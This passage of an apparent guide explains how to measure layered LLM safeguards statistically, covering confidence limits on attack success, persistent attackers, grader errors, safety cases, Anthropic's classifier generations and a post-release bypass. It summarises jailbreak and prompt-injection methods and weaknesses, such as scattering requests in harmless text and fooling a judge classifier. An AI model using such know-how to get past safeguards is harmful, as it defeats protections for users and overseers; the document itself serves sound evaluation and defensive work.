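upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Attempts, none successful | 95% upper limit | Successes this allows in 100,000 similar attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 2,950 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 990 |
| 600 | 0.50% | 500 |
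| 3,000 | 0.10% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

An owner who expects 100,000 attempts a month therefore can't rule out about 1,000 successes a month, even if none of 300 test attempts succeeded. Meeting a pass mark of 0.5% takes about 600 test attempts with no successes, or about 950 with one.

The same reasoning gives an interval for any number of successes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) defines the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, as the set of success rates that a statistical test would not reject given the result. If 30 of 1,000 attacks succeed, the 95% interval runs from 2.0% to 4.3%.

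The usual textbook confidence interval fails when successes are rare. Its width depends on the measured rate, so zero successes give an interval from 0% to 0%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) states that this interval is erratic for rates near 0 or 1, and that the exact interval tends to be too wide.

Statisticians disagree about whether that extra width is worthwhile. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) favours the exact interval because its coverage is guaranteed when the true rate is near zero. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that two alternatives, the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals, performed best on simulated pass-or-fail data. For zero successes in 300 attempts, the upper ends of the two-sided intervals are 1.2% (exact), 1.3% (Wilson) and 0.8% (Jeffreys), so the choice of interval matters much less than the number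 of attempts.

The tester should also fix that number in advance. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) shows that exact limits can jump up and down as samples arrive. A tester who checks after every batch and stops as soon as the limit falls below the pass mark will approve some stacks that should have failed.

### Attempts unlike those in the test

These limits apply only to further attempts of the same kind. The guard model failed nine times in 300 against the search for fluent prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 1.6% to 5.6% for its failure rate, but the rewriting attack got past it 19% of the time.

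More attempts of the same kind don't solve this problem. The software developer Willison (2026) comments on a case in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit on their success rate would be 0.05%, but Willison points out that these failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would also fail.

Attempts may also not be fully independent. The 300 attacks on the Llama-2 stack were three runs on each of 100 requests. If the runs on a request always ended the same way, the test would contain 100 independent results, and the upper limit would be 3%. Runs on the same request against the undefended model had an average correlation of about 0.3. If the stack's failures are correlated to the same degree, the 300 attempts are equivalent to about 190 independent ones, and the limit is 1.6%.

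Anthropic reports a larger test of this kind in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document describing the model's safety tests. Attackers made ten attempts at prompt injection in each of 129 web-browsing scenarios, and none succeeded when the model's strongest safeguards were on. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent gives an upper limit of 0.2% on the success rate per attempt. Treating each scenario as one result gives an upper limit of 2.3% on the share of scenarios that an attacker could beat within ten attempts. The second figure is safer to rely on because successes without the safeguards were clustered by scenario, with 3.7% of attempts succeeding, all in the same 11 scenarios.

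### Persistent attackers

If each attempt has the same chance p of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

A 1% chance per attempt becomes 63% over 100 attempts and 98% over 400.

Real attempts rarely fit this formula, mainly because some requests are much easier than others. If the 1% average arises because one request in 100 always succeeds and the rest never do, an attacker who tries every request 100 times still succeeds on only 1% of them. Results from prompt injection tests fall between this case and the formula's prediction. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the first two rows below, and the others come from Anthropic's system card.

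| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, later Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Claude Opus 5, operating a computer | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

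All of the roughly 15 successes in the bottom row came from one scenario. The success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, so the 0.54% average does not match the rate in any scenario. An owner whose product resembles the vulnerable scenario would face a risk far above the average.

Attempts may also not be independent because the attacker or the service responds to earlier ones. An attacker who learns from each refusal may be more likely to succeed than the formula predicts, while a service that bans suspicious accounts may stop the attempts early.

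The tester should therefore report success at several numbers of attempts, up to the budget in the threat model. A single figure can also be misleading about which attack is stronger, because the ranking can change with more attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. One randomly altered letters and capitals, and the other used a trained model to write additions to the prompt. The random changes did worse on the first attempt but had overtaken the trained model by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained model on 75%.

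Running 1,000 attempts per request is expensive, so Feng and colleagues looked for a way to predict the result from 100. The obvious method, applying the formula to each request's own measured rate, gave predictions that were too low by 12 percentage points on average. It assumes that a request will never succeed if all 100 attempts failed.

Their method instead assumes that success rates vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts,

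share resisting N attempts ≈ share resisting n attempts × (n/N)^α,

where α comes from fitting the curve to the test results. If 40% of requests resist 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% will resist 1,000. The average error fell to 1.7 points. On this model every request eventually gives way, so it would overstate the risk for a stack that blocks some requests completely. It is also no help when a test finds no successes at all.

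Some testers count an attack on a request as successful only if every attempt works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses this rule to measure reliability. The success rate under this rule falls as attempts increase. The rule suits tests that model an attacker who gets only one chance, but an attacker trying to obtain order records or trigger a dangerous command may need to succeed only once.

### Comparing two stacks on the same items

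Two stacks are easier to compare if both face the same requests. A paired comparison counts only the requests on which their results differ. If the stacks were equally good, each of these requests would be as likely to favour one as the other. McNemar's exact test calculates the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used this test on the layer that garbles copies of the prompt and takes a vote. Attack success was 74% without the layer and 65% with it, and the 95% intervals (69% to 79% and 59% to 70%) overlap slightly. In the paired results, 43 attempts succeeded only without the layer and 15 only with it. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about three times in 10,000. The true probability is probably somewhat higher, because the three runs on each request are related. Even so, the paired test detects a difference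 that someone comparing only the intervals might have dismissed.

The two stacks must produce different outcomes on at least six items before this test can reach the usual 5% level, even if every difference favours the same stack. Tests with few scenarios often have too few such differences. VentureBeat reports that by the 200th attempt, prompt injection had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of computer-use scenarios in Anthropic's later test. If Anthropic used 14 here too, the difference is not statistically significant, however the 11 and the 8 overlap. The safeguards may well have helped, but with only 14 scenarios, these results would not establish that by this test.

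Repeating the test with different random seeds (the numbers that set a program's random choices) shows how much the result depends on luck. Each repeat has to rerun the whole test, including the search for attack prompts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that collecting many responses within one run does not count as repeating the procedure.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's six-layer stack did worse than predicted in all three runs, by 12, 9 and 9 percentage points. They combined the runs into one test, which gave a p-value of 0.0018. Testing each run separately and reporting the lowest p-value would have raised the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%.

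### Choosing the best of many combinations

Choosing the best-scoring stack creates the same problem on a larger scale. Five optional layers give 32 combinations. Suppose all 32 have a true attack success rate of 5%, and the tester makes 300 attempts on each. An average of 15 attempts will succeed per combination, but if the results are independent, the luckiest combination will typically have only about eight successes, or 2.7%. An owner who accepts rates up to 3% would deploy it, although it is no better than the other 31.

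Results for different combinations tend to rise and fall together when they are tested on the same requests, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The effect also grows with the number of combinations, and Sharma and colleagues had more than 700 to choose from. The usual confidence interval for 8 successes in 300 doesn't correct for the effect, because it is valid only if the tester chose the combination before seeing the results.

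The remedy is to choose a stack using one set of requests and attacks, then test it once on a second set that played no part in the choice. In this example, about 15 attacks would probably succeed against the chosen stack on the second set, so it would fail. If the owner then tries the runner-up and further stacks on the second set, that set becomes part of the choice and is no longer an independent test.

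### How much the grader matters

All of these calculations assume the success labels are correct. Most tests use an automated grader, which can change the result more than the choice of stack does.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* describes an extreme case in which requests were translated into less common languages. A grader that looked only for refusal phrases counted 96% of the attacks as successful, while a language model following a written rubric counted 2.7%. The researchers read 50 final responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

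The choice of grader can also reverse a comparison between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test in which a rule-based grader gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the grader, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Comparing graders with human labels shows whether they overcount or undercount harmful responses. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) made this comparison on 596 responses. For every 100 responses that people labelled harmful, a specially trained classifier would report about 117. Three general chat models would report between about 7 and 80, mostly because they missed harmful responses. Gao also used the classifier's published weights to craft changes that made it miss 21 of 30 harmful responses it had confidently recognised. An attack search guided by a grader's score could likewise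 exploit that grader's mistakes, so a different grader should assign the final labels.

If the true success rate is s, and the grader recognises a share t of real successes and wrongly flags a share f of failures,

reported success rate = s × t + (1 − s) × f.

Suppose a grader correctly flags 90% of successful attacks (t) and wrongly flags 2% of failed ones (f). If attacks succeed 70% of the time without defences and 1% with them, the measured success rates will be 63.6% and 2.9%. The first is too low, and the second is nearly three times the true rate. When the defences are strong, false alarms can outnumber real successes.

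Repeated attempts make false positives a bigger problem if one flagged response is enough to count a request as a success. With independent errors, a grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would mark 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 attempts each, even if no attack worked.

This complicates a worrying result from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. Llama-2 gave no harmful answers when it had one try at each of 50 harmful requests in their original wording. When it answered each request 100 times, the rubric grader flagged at least one answer as harmful for half of the requests. A grader that checked every answer and wrongly flagged 0.7% of them could produce that figure even if none were harmful. From an informal reading, one of the researchers put the share at about 42%, so much of the increase is probably real. Testers should give unmodified requests as many attempts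 as the attack gets, or they may credit the attack with successes that repetition alone would have produced.

### When the same input gives a different result

Alotaibi and Ahmed set their grader to the least random setting available and sent it identical prompts twice. Across 6,474 pairs of calls, the rubric score changed in 17.6% and the success label in 4.7%. They therefore graded each distinct response five times and applied the majority label wherever the same text appeared. Otherwise, two defences that produced identical responses could have seemed to differ.

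The protected model's outputs varied too. In a rerun of 700 prompts on settings that should always select the most probable next word, 6.3% of the responses changed. A typical changed response matched the original for 448 characters before diverging. When two words are almost equally probable, tiny rounding differences can change which one is selected, and those differences depend on which other prompts the computer is processing at the same time. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this. Testers should save the responses and have every grader use the saved copies.

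Most of the variation came from the attack rather than the grading. Two sets of grades for the same responses had an average correlation of 0.93, while separate attacks on the undefended model had a correlation of 0.62. A tester who can afford either more grading or more attack runs would therefore learn more from the attack runs.

### Responses the grader would not judge

Graders based on safety-trained models sometimes refuse to grade. Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses. Software that looks for a success label could easily record these responses as failed attacks, but a second grader from another developer judged 167 of them harmful.

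Counting the grader's refusals as failed attacks would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for every defence except the guard model. The grader refused none of the guard model's responses under the main attack, because the guard model had already blocked nearly everything. The error would therefore have made the weaker defences look better without changing the result for the strongest. Testers should record refusals to grade as a separate result, send the ungraded responses to another grader or a person, and report the range of success rates possible given the refusals.

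### Checking the labels by hand

One of the researchers also labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. The sample concentrated on difficult cases.

| Responses | Number | Agreement with the automated label |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's five judgments were split | 341 | 56% |
| The grader declined and the second grader decided | 197 | 77% |
| The grader's five judgments were unanimous | 80 | 79% |

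Asking a grader five times reduces random variation, but the bottom row shows that it can still give the same wrong answer every time. The human labels were not perfectly consistent either. The researcher gave the same label as before to 93% of the 124 responses that came up again.

The researcher judged 494 of the 618 responses harmful, while the automated graders judged 402 harmful. Using the human labels where they existed raised the measured attack success rate by up to six percentage points per defence. That difference is far too small to explain the guard model's advantage under the main attack, but large enough to change how the weaker layers rank.

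When the combined defences are strong, few attacks appear to succeed, so people can check every apparent success. They can usually check only a random sample of the apparent failures. If a grader labels 30 attempts as successes and 970 as failures, and a person checks 300 of the failures without finding a mistake, up to about 1% of the failures could still be wrong. That would be about ten missed successes, on top of the 30 the grader found.

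## Deciding whether to deploy, and when to test again

Test results show how a stack performed against particular attacks over a few weeks. An owner who deploys the stack expects similar protection for months, against attackers who took no part in the tests. If the owner states that expectation as a claim, with its evidence and assumptions, other people can check it and the owner can tell when to withdraw it.

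### Writing the claim

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps. Developers state their requirements, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, and plan regular reassessments. In the last step, they decide whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient, and justify that decision.

The institute distinguishes three kinds of safeguard. System safeguards stop users from getting harmful results, access safeguards keep dangerous people out, and maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time. Filters, judges and gates on actions are system safeguards, so testing them provides no evidence about the other two kinds. The institute also recommends that outsiders gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.

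For the customer-support assistant, the claim might be: "From January to June 2027, people using the public chat page will obtain another customer's order details in at most 0.5% of attempts, and the assistant will refuse at most 2% of ordinary requests." The claim would apply only to one version of the model, with five named layers in a fixed order. The table shows what might support the claim.

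| Part of the claim | Evidence | Assumption | Reason to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.5% of attempts succeed | Adaptive attacks on the full stack | Attackers make no more than 500 attempts per request | Someone finds a reliable way through within that budget |
| At most 2% of ordinary requests are refused | Tests on recent customer traffic | Customers keep asking similar things | Refusals rise above 2% in any month |
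| Text planted in help articles can't expose orders | Prompt injection tests | Only staff can edit the articles | The company lets customers edit them |
| The deployed system is the one tested | Logs of versions, thresholds and layer order | Staff log every change | The logs don't match the test record |
| Staff can stop a leak quickly | A rehearsed shutdown of order lookup | Staff notice leaks within a day | A leak goes unnoticed for longer |

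The owner should withdraw the claim when an important assumption fails, even if no attack has succeeded. If customers can edit help articles, for example, the earlier injection tests no longer cover everyone who could plant an instruction.

### A published safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. One is an argument that the model isn't capable of causing the harm, and the other is an argument that safeguards adequately control a model that is capable of it.

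Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote the second kind for a hypothetical AI assistant. Their attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who wants to cause large-scale harm. Their main claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the risk above a set threshold. Three claims support it: the assistant could raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one particular route, the safeguards and the developer's procedures keep that risk low enough, and the safeguards will stay in place.

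The main evidence is how long testers take to get round the safeguards. Testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many they obtain over time. A separate test measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the first result. The total is an estimate that combines separate tests, so it could be wrong if bans and filters affect each other.

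Clymer and colleagues convert these times into a yearly risk:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the damage from one success, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. If an attacker makes Q requests a day and needs r answers, the work takes r/Q days without safeguards. With safeguards it takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the extra time spent evading them. The risk that the assistant adds is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant at all. (The printed formula for the risk with no assistant uses the success curve for an unprotected one, apparently by mistake.)

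Safeguards that a patient attacker can beat may still prevent most of the harm. As an invented example, suppose 100 people attempt an attack each year, each needs 60 answers from the assistant at two a day, and those who get all 60 have a 10% chance of success. If 40 attackers would persist for the necessary 30 days, about four would succeed each year without safeguards. If evading the safeguards takes another 45 days and only five attackers would persist for all 75, the expected number falls to 0.5. If 0.2 attacks a year would have succeeded without the assistant, the assistant adds 0.3 successes a year with safeguards and 3.8 without them.

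The developer in the example keeps testing after release and must correct any dangerous deployment within a month, if necessary by restricting access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure of all the safeguards and found that the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so one month was fast enough. This result depends on attackers needing a long time to do harm. The support assistant could leak an order record in a single answer, so its owner would need to be able to switch off order lookup immediately.

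Much of the evidence in this safety case is expert judgement, including the choice of harmful requests and most of the numbers in the risk model, which Clymer and colleagues call a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. An owner could reasonably use the model to find which assumptions matter most, but its final risk figure is too uncertain to settle a close decision.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

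Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a good case study because the company has published results for several generations. They protect Claude models against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version used one classifier for prompts and another for answers, both trained on artificial examples based on a written set of rules called the "constitution".

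Anthropic's 2025 tests of that version used 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by about 23% and raised the refusal rate in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports two weaknesses that later testing found in this design. The prompt classifier could miss a harmful request scattered through harmless text, and the answer classifier, which never saw the prompt, could miss an answer in disguised language. Exploiting these weaknesses also made the model less capable, with two such attacks cutting its accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Attackers might still find versions that degrade the answers less.

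Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its prompt. To save computation, the next version checked all traffic with a small classifier and sent only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the production version, a probe that reads the main model's activations checks traffic first and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores. The separate classifier can't stop an attack that the probe fails to send on, so multiplying their miss rates would give the wrong overall miss rate, as it did for the rules and judge in Anthropic's coding agent.

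Anthropic paid outside testers to look for a single strategy that would get a protected model to answer eight dangerous questions. The study counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Added computation, relative to the older design | Ordinary traffic refused |
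|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and easy to verify. The evidence for better protection is much weaker. One vulnerability in 198,000 queries gives a 95% interval of about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the rates for all four systems. If the production version were no better than the older design, a result at least this favourable would occur about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between tests.

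Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% of traffic with the older design in the table to 0.05%. The paper's headline comparison shows a larger fall, from 0.38% to 0.05%, because it takes its starting figure from the original 2025 study. The production version refused slightly more traffic than the two intermediate versions.

Testers found four universal jailbreaks for the older design, after an average of 27 hours each. These were strategies that got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Testers found one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none for the last two systems. However, experts outside the paid programme later found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

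According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, government testers at the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found vulnerabilities in the classifiers, both before and after deployment. Anyone who claims that nobody has found a universal jailbreak should therefore say who looked and for how long. For the production version, paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours looking.

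### A bypass found after release

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how a bypass of another set of the company's safeguards led it to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Three days after their release on 9 June, the US government imposed export controls on both models because researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

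The Amazon researchers got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, and argued that the bypass was minor. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes it harder to get dangerous requests through, and in Anthropic's view the bypass only let through requests within the margin. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it says CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

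Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and restored general access to Fable on 1 July. The company had trained the classifier to stop that technique, so the 99% figure is weak evidence of how well it blocks other attacks. The new classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often, so after a repair like this a tester would need to measure both attack success and false refusals again.

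Defences also need retesting after a change that reduces false refusals. At launch, Fable blocked almost all questions about biology and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier reduced these transfers by about 85% in the company's tests. The announcement says that the new classifier still generally catches harmful content, but it doesn't give miss rates from before and after the change, so readers can't tell whether the model became easier to misuse.

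Transfers to a weaker model also make false refusals harder to count. If the weaker model answers a harmless question well, the user may have lost very little, so the tester has to decide in advance whether to count such a transfer as a false refusal.

### One model for two groups of users

Anthropic still offers the same model in two versions with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced them on 9 November. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

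Lighter safeguards can be adequate for a small, vetted group. If a public version has 1,000 malicious users and each has a 1% chance of getting seriously harmful help, the expected number who succeed is ten. If a restricted version has only one malicious user, who has an 80% chance of success because the safeguards are weaker, the expected number is 0.8.

The second figure depends almost entirely on the vetting. If poor checks or stolen accounts let in 20 malicious users, the expected number of successes would be 16, more than with the public version. The tester would therefore have to examine how the company approves organisations and protects their accounts, because a low attack success rate on the public version would not show whether it does either well.

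GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment, because one model may have different safeguards on different platforms. Likewise, if the company tested a version of the support assistant meant for 40 trained employees and then opened it to the public, it would need a new claim that the safeguards are adequate.

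### What developers disclose

A system card is often the only evidence a business customer has about the provider's own layers of defence. To judge the combined defences from it, the customer would want test results with no safeguards, with all of them, with each layer on its own, and with each layer removed in turn.

Anthropic's system cards supply some of this. The July card for Claude Opus 5 compares prompt injection with and without added safeguards, which shows their combined effect but not which layer was responsible. The September *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 presents them as one model in two configurations with different safeguards. The November card for version 5.2 has separate chapters on safeguards and on agents, according to the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

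*Constitutional Classifiers++* cites 2025 documents in which OpenAI describes some of its layers of defence. A quick filter looks for dangerous topics and passes suspicious material to a classifier that uses more compute. This description helps a tester work out which failures could let an attack through, but a customer would also need each layer's miss rate.

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compared four companies' published safeguards against biological misuse for earlier models and concluded that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given a reasonable outline of their plans. GovAI more recently judged that evaluations mostly examine model-level safeguards and leave out other parts of the stack, such as access controls and monitoring after release.

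An outside test can at least compare whole systems under the same conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports how much it would cost to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

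A customer can use that comparison to rule out a provider, but not to conclude that a remaining model is adequate for the customer's own application. The comparison covers only particular versions and kinds of harm. A support assistant built on a model that withstood the attacks could still leak order records through a badly designed lookup tool.

### Choosing between two stacks

Suppose the support assistant's owner has to choose between two stacks. Before testing, the owner decided that a stack would pass only if its 95% upper limits were at most 0.5% for the success rate of the most successful attack and 2% for false refusals. The company expects 2,000 attack attempts and 100,000 harmless requests a month. All the figures are invented.

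| | Stack A | Stack B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks in 3,000 attempts | 3 (0.10%) | 8 (0.27%) |
| Upper limit on attack success | 0.26% | 0.48% |
| Refusals in 5,000 harmless requests | 140 (2.8%) | 60 (1.2%) |
| Upper limit on false refusals | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Expected leaks per month | 2 | 5.3 |
| Expected false refusals per month | 2,800 | 1,200 |
| Meets the pass mark | No | Yes |

The owner should choose stack B, even though more attacks succeeded against it. Stack A refuses too many customers, and the difference in refusals is much clearer than the difference in successful attacks, which could be due to chance. Even if both stacks faced the same 3,000 attempts, the difference between three successes against A and eight against B would not be statistically significant, however the successes overlap.

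An owner who thinks leaks are worse than the pass mark implies might still want stack A. At the measured rates, it would prevent about 3.3 leaks a month and refuse an additional 1,600 harmless requests, or roughly 480 refusals for every leak prevented. That could be worthwhile if the records contained medical details. But the owner should have considered this when setting the pass mark, before seeing the results.

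The owner could reasonably loosen stack A's filters so that it refuses fewer customers, but that would create a third stack. The owner can't assume that the new stack would keep A's low attack success rate.

Stack B passes only narrowly. The 0.48% limit holds only if all 3,000 attempts are independent. If they carried only as much information as 2,000 independent ones, the limit would rise to about 0.55% and stack B would fail too. The tester should therefore decide before the test how to count repeated attempts.

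If neither stack passes, the company can still reduce what an attack could achieve. It might launch the assistant without order lookup, so that it answers only from public help articles. Attackers could still make the assistant say something embarrassing, but they couldn't obtain another customer's records through it. The company could add the lookup tool later, after another test.

### When to test again

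A passing result applies to the system as tested. The table shows which changes should trigger another test and where to start.

| Change | Why the old result may no longer apply | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model, a filter or a judge | It may miss different attacks | The full stack, then each layer removed |
| New threshold or layer order | Later layers may receive different inputs | Attacks and harmless requests on the full stack |
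| New tool or data source | Attackers may have a new goal or a new way in | Attacks that use the new tool or source |
| New attack family | The most successful attack may have changed | The new attack, adapted to the full stack |
| New group of users | Attackers and ordinary requests may both differ | The threat model, then recent harmless traffic |

A small technical change can have a large effect. Resetting the thresholds of Alotaibi and Ahmed's anomaly filter nearly doubled attack success against it. An owner who treated the reset as routine maintenance would have kept relying on the attack success rate measured before the change.

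The owner may not know that a component has changed. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 to judge 112 batches of actions, but the provider used Claude Opus 4.8 for 50 of them. For 36 of those 50, the only evidence of the switch was a field in each response naming the model that produced it. Opus 4.8 mostly judged one of the three collections, so comparing the collections also partly meant comparing the two models.

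Yang had requested this judge by a general name. Where a provider offers dated versions, testers should request one and record the version named in every response. If that version doesn't match the one requested, they can set the result aside and repeat the test. The same check in the deployed system would alert its owner if the version changed.

A fixed attack set is useful for detecting unannounced changes. The owner can run the same few hundred attacks and harmless requests every night and look for an unusual number of changed results. Some variation is normal even on the least random settings, so the owner should measure it first and set the alarm above that level. A night without an alarm doesn't show that the system can resist new attacks, so the company still needs regular adaptive tests.

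When somebody reports a new attack, the model's owner must decide how urgent it is. Anthropic proposes scoring a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A method that works at the first attempt and is already circulating online might justify switching off a feature the same day, while one that takes an expert weeks and enables a single minor behaviour could wait for the next planned test.

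### What European law requires

In the European Union, some owners will also have a legal duty to protect their systems. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and in assessing people's credit, to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. Where appropriate, their security measures must address poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. An ordinary shop's support assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

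Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a maximum attack success rate, so a company has to choose and justify its own. The Act requires providers to state accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. It doesn't require tests with each defence removed in turn, though such tests could help a company explain why its combination of defences is appropriate.

The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Owners should therefore take their deadline from the current amended text.

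Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them started a year later. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. The code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk. It commits signatories to assess and reduce serious risks.

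The code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to models, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. They say evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. In a combined-defence test, an evaluator who can use only the finished product can measure how often attacks get through, but needs the developer's help to switch off individual layers and find out what each contributes.
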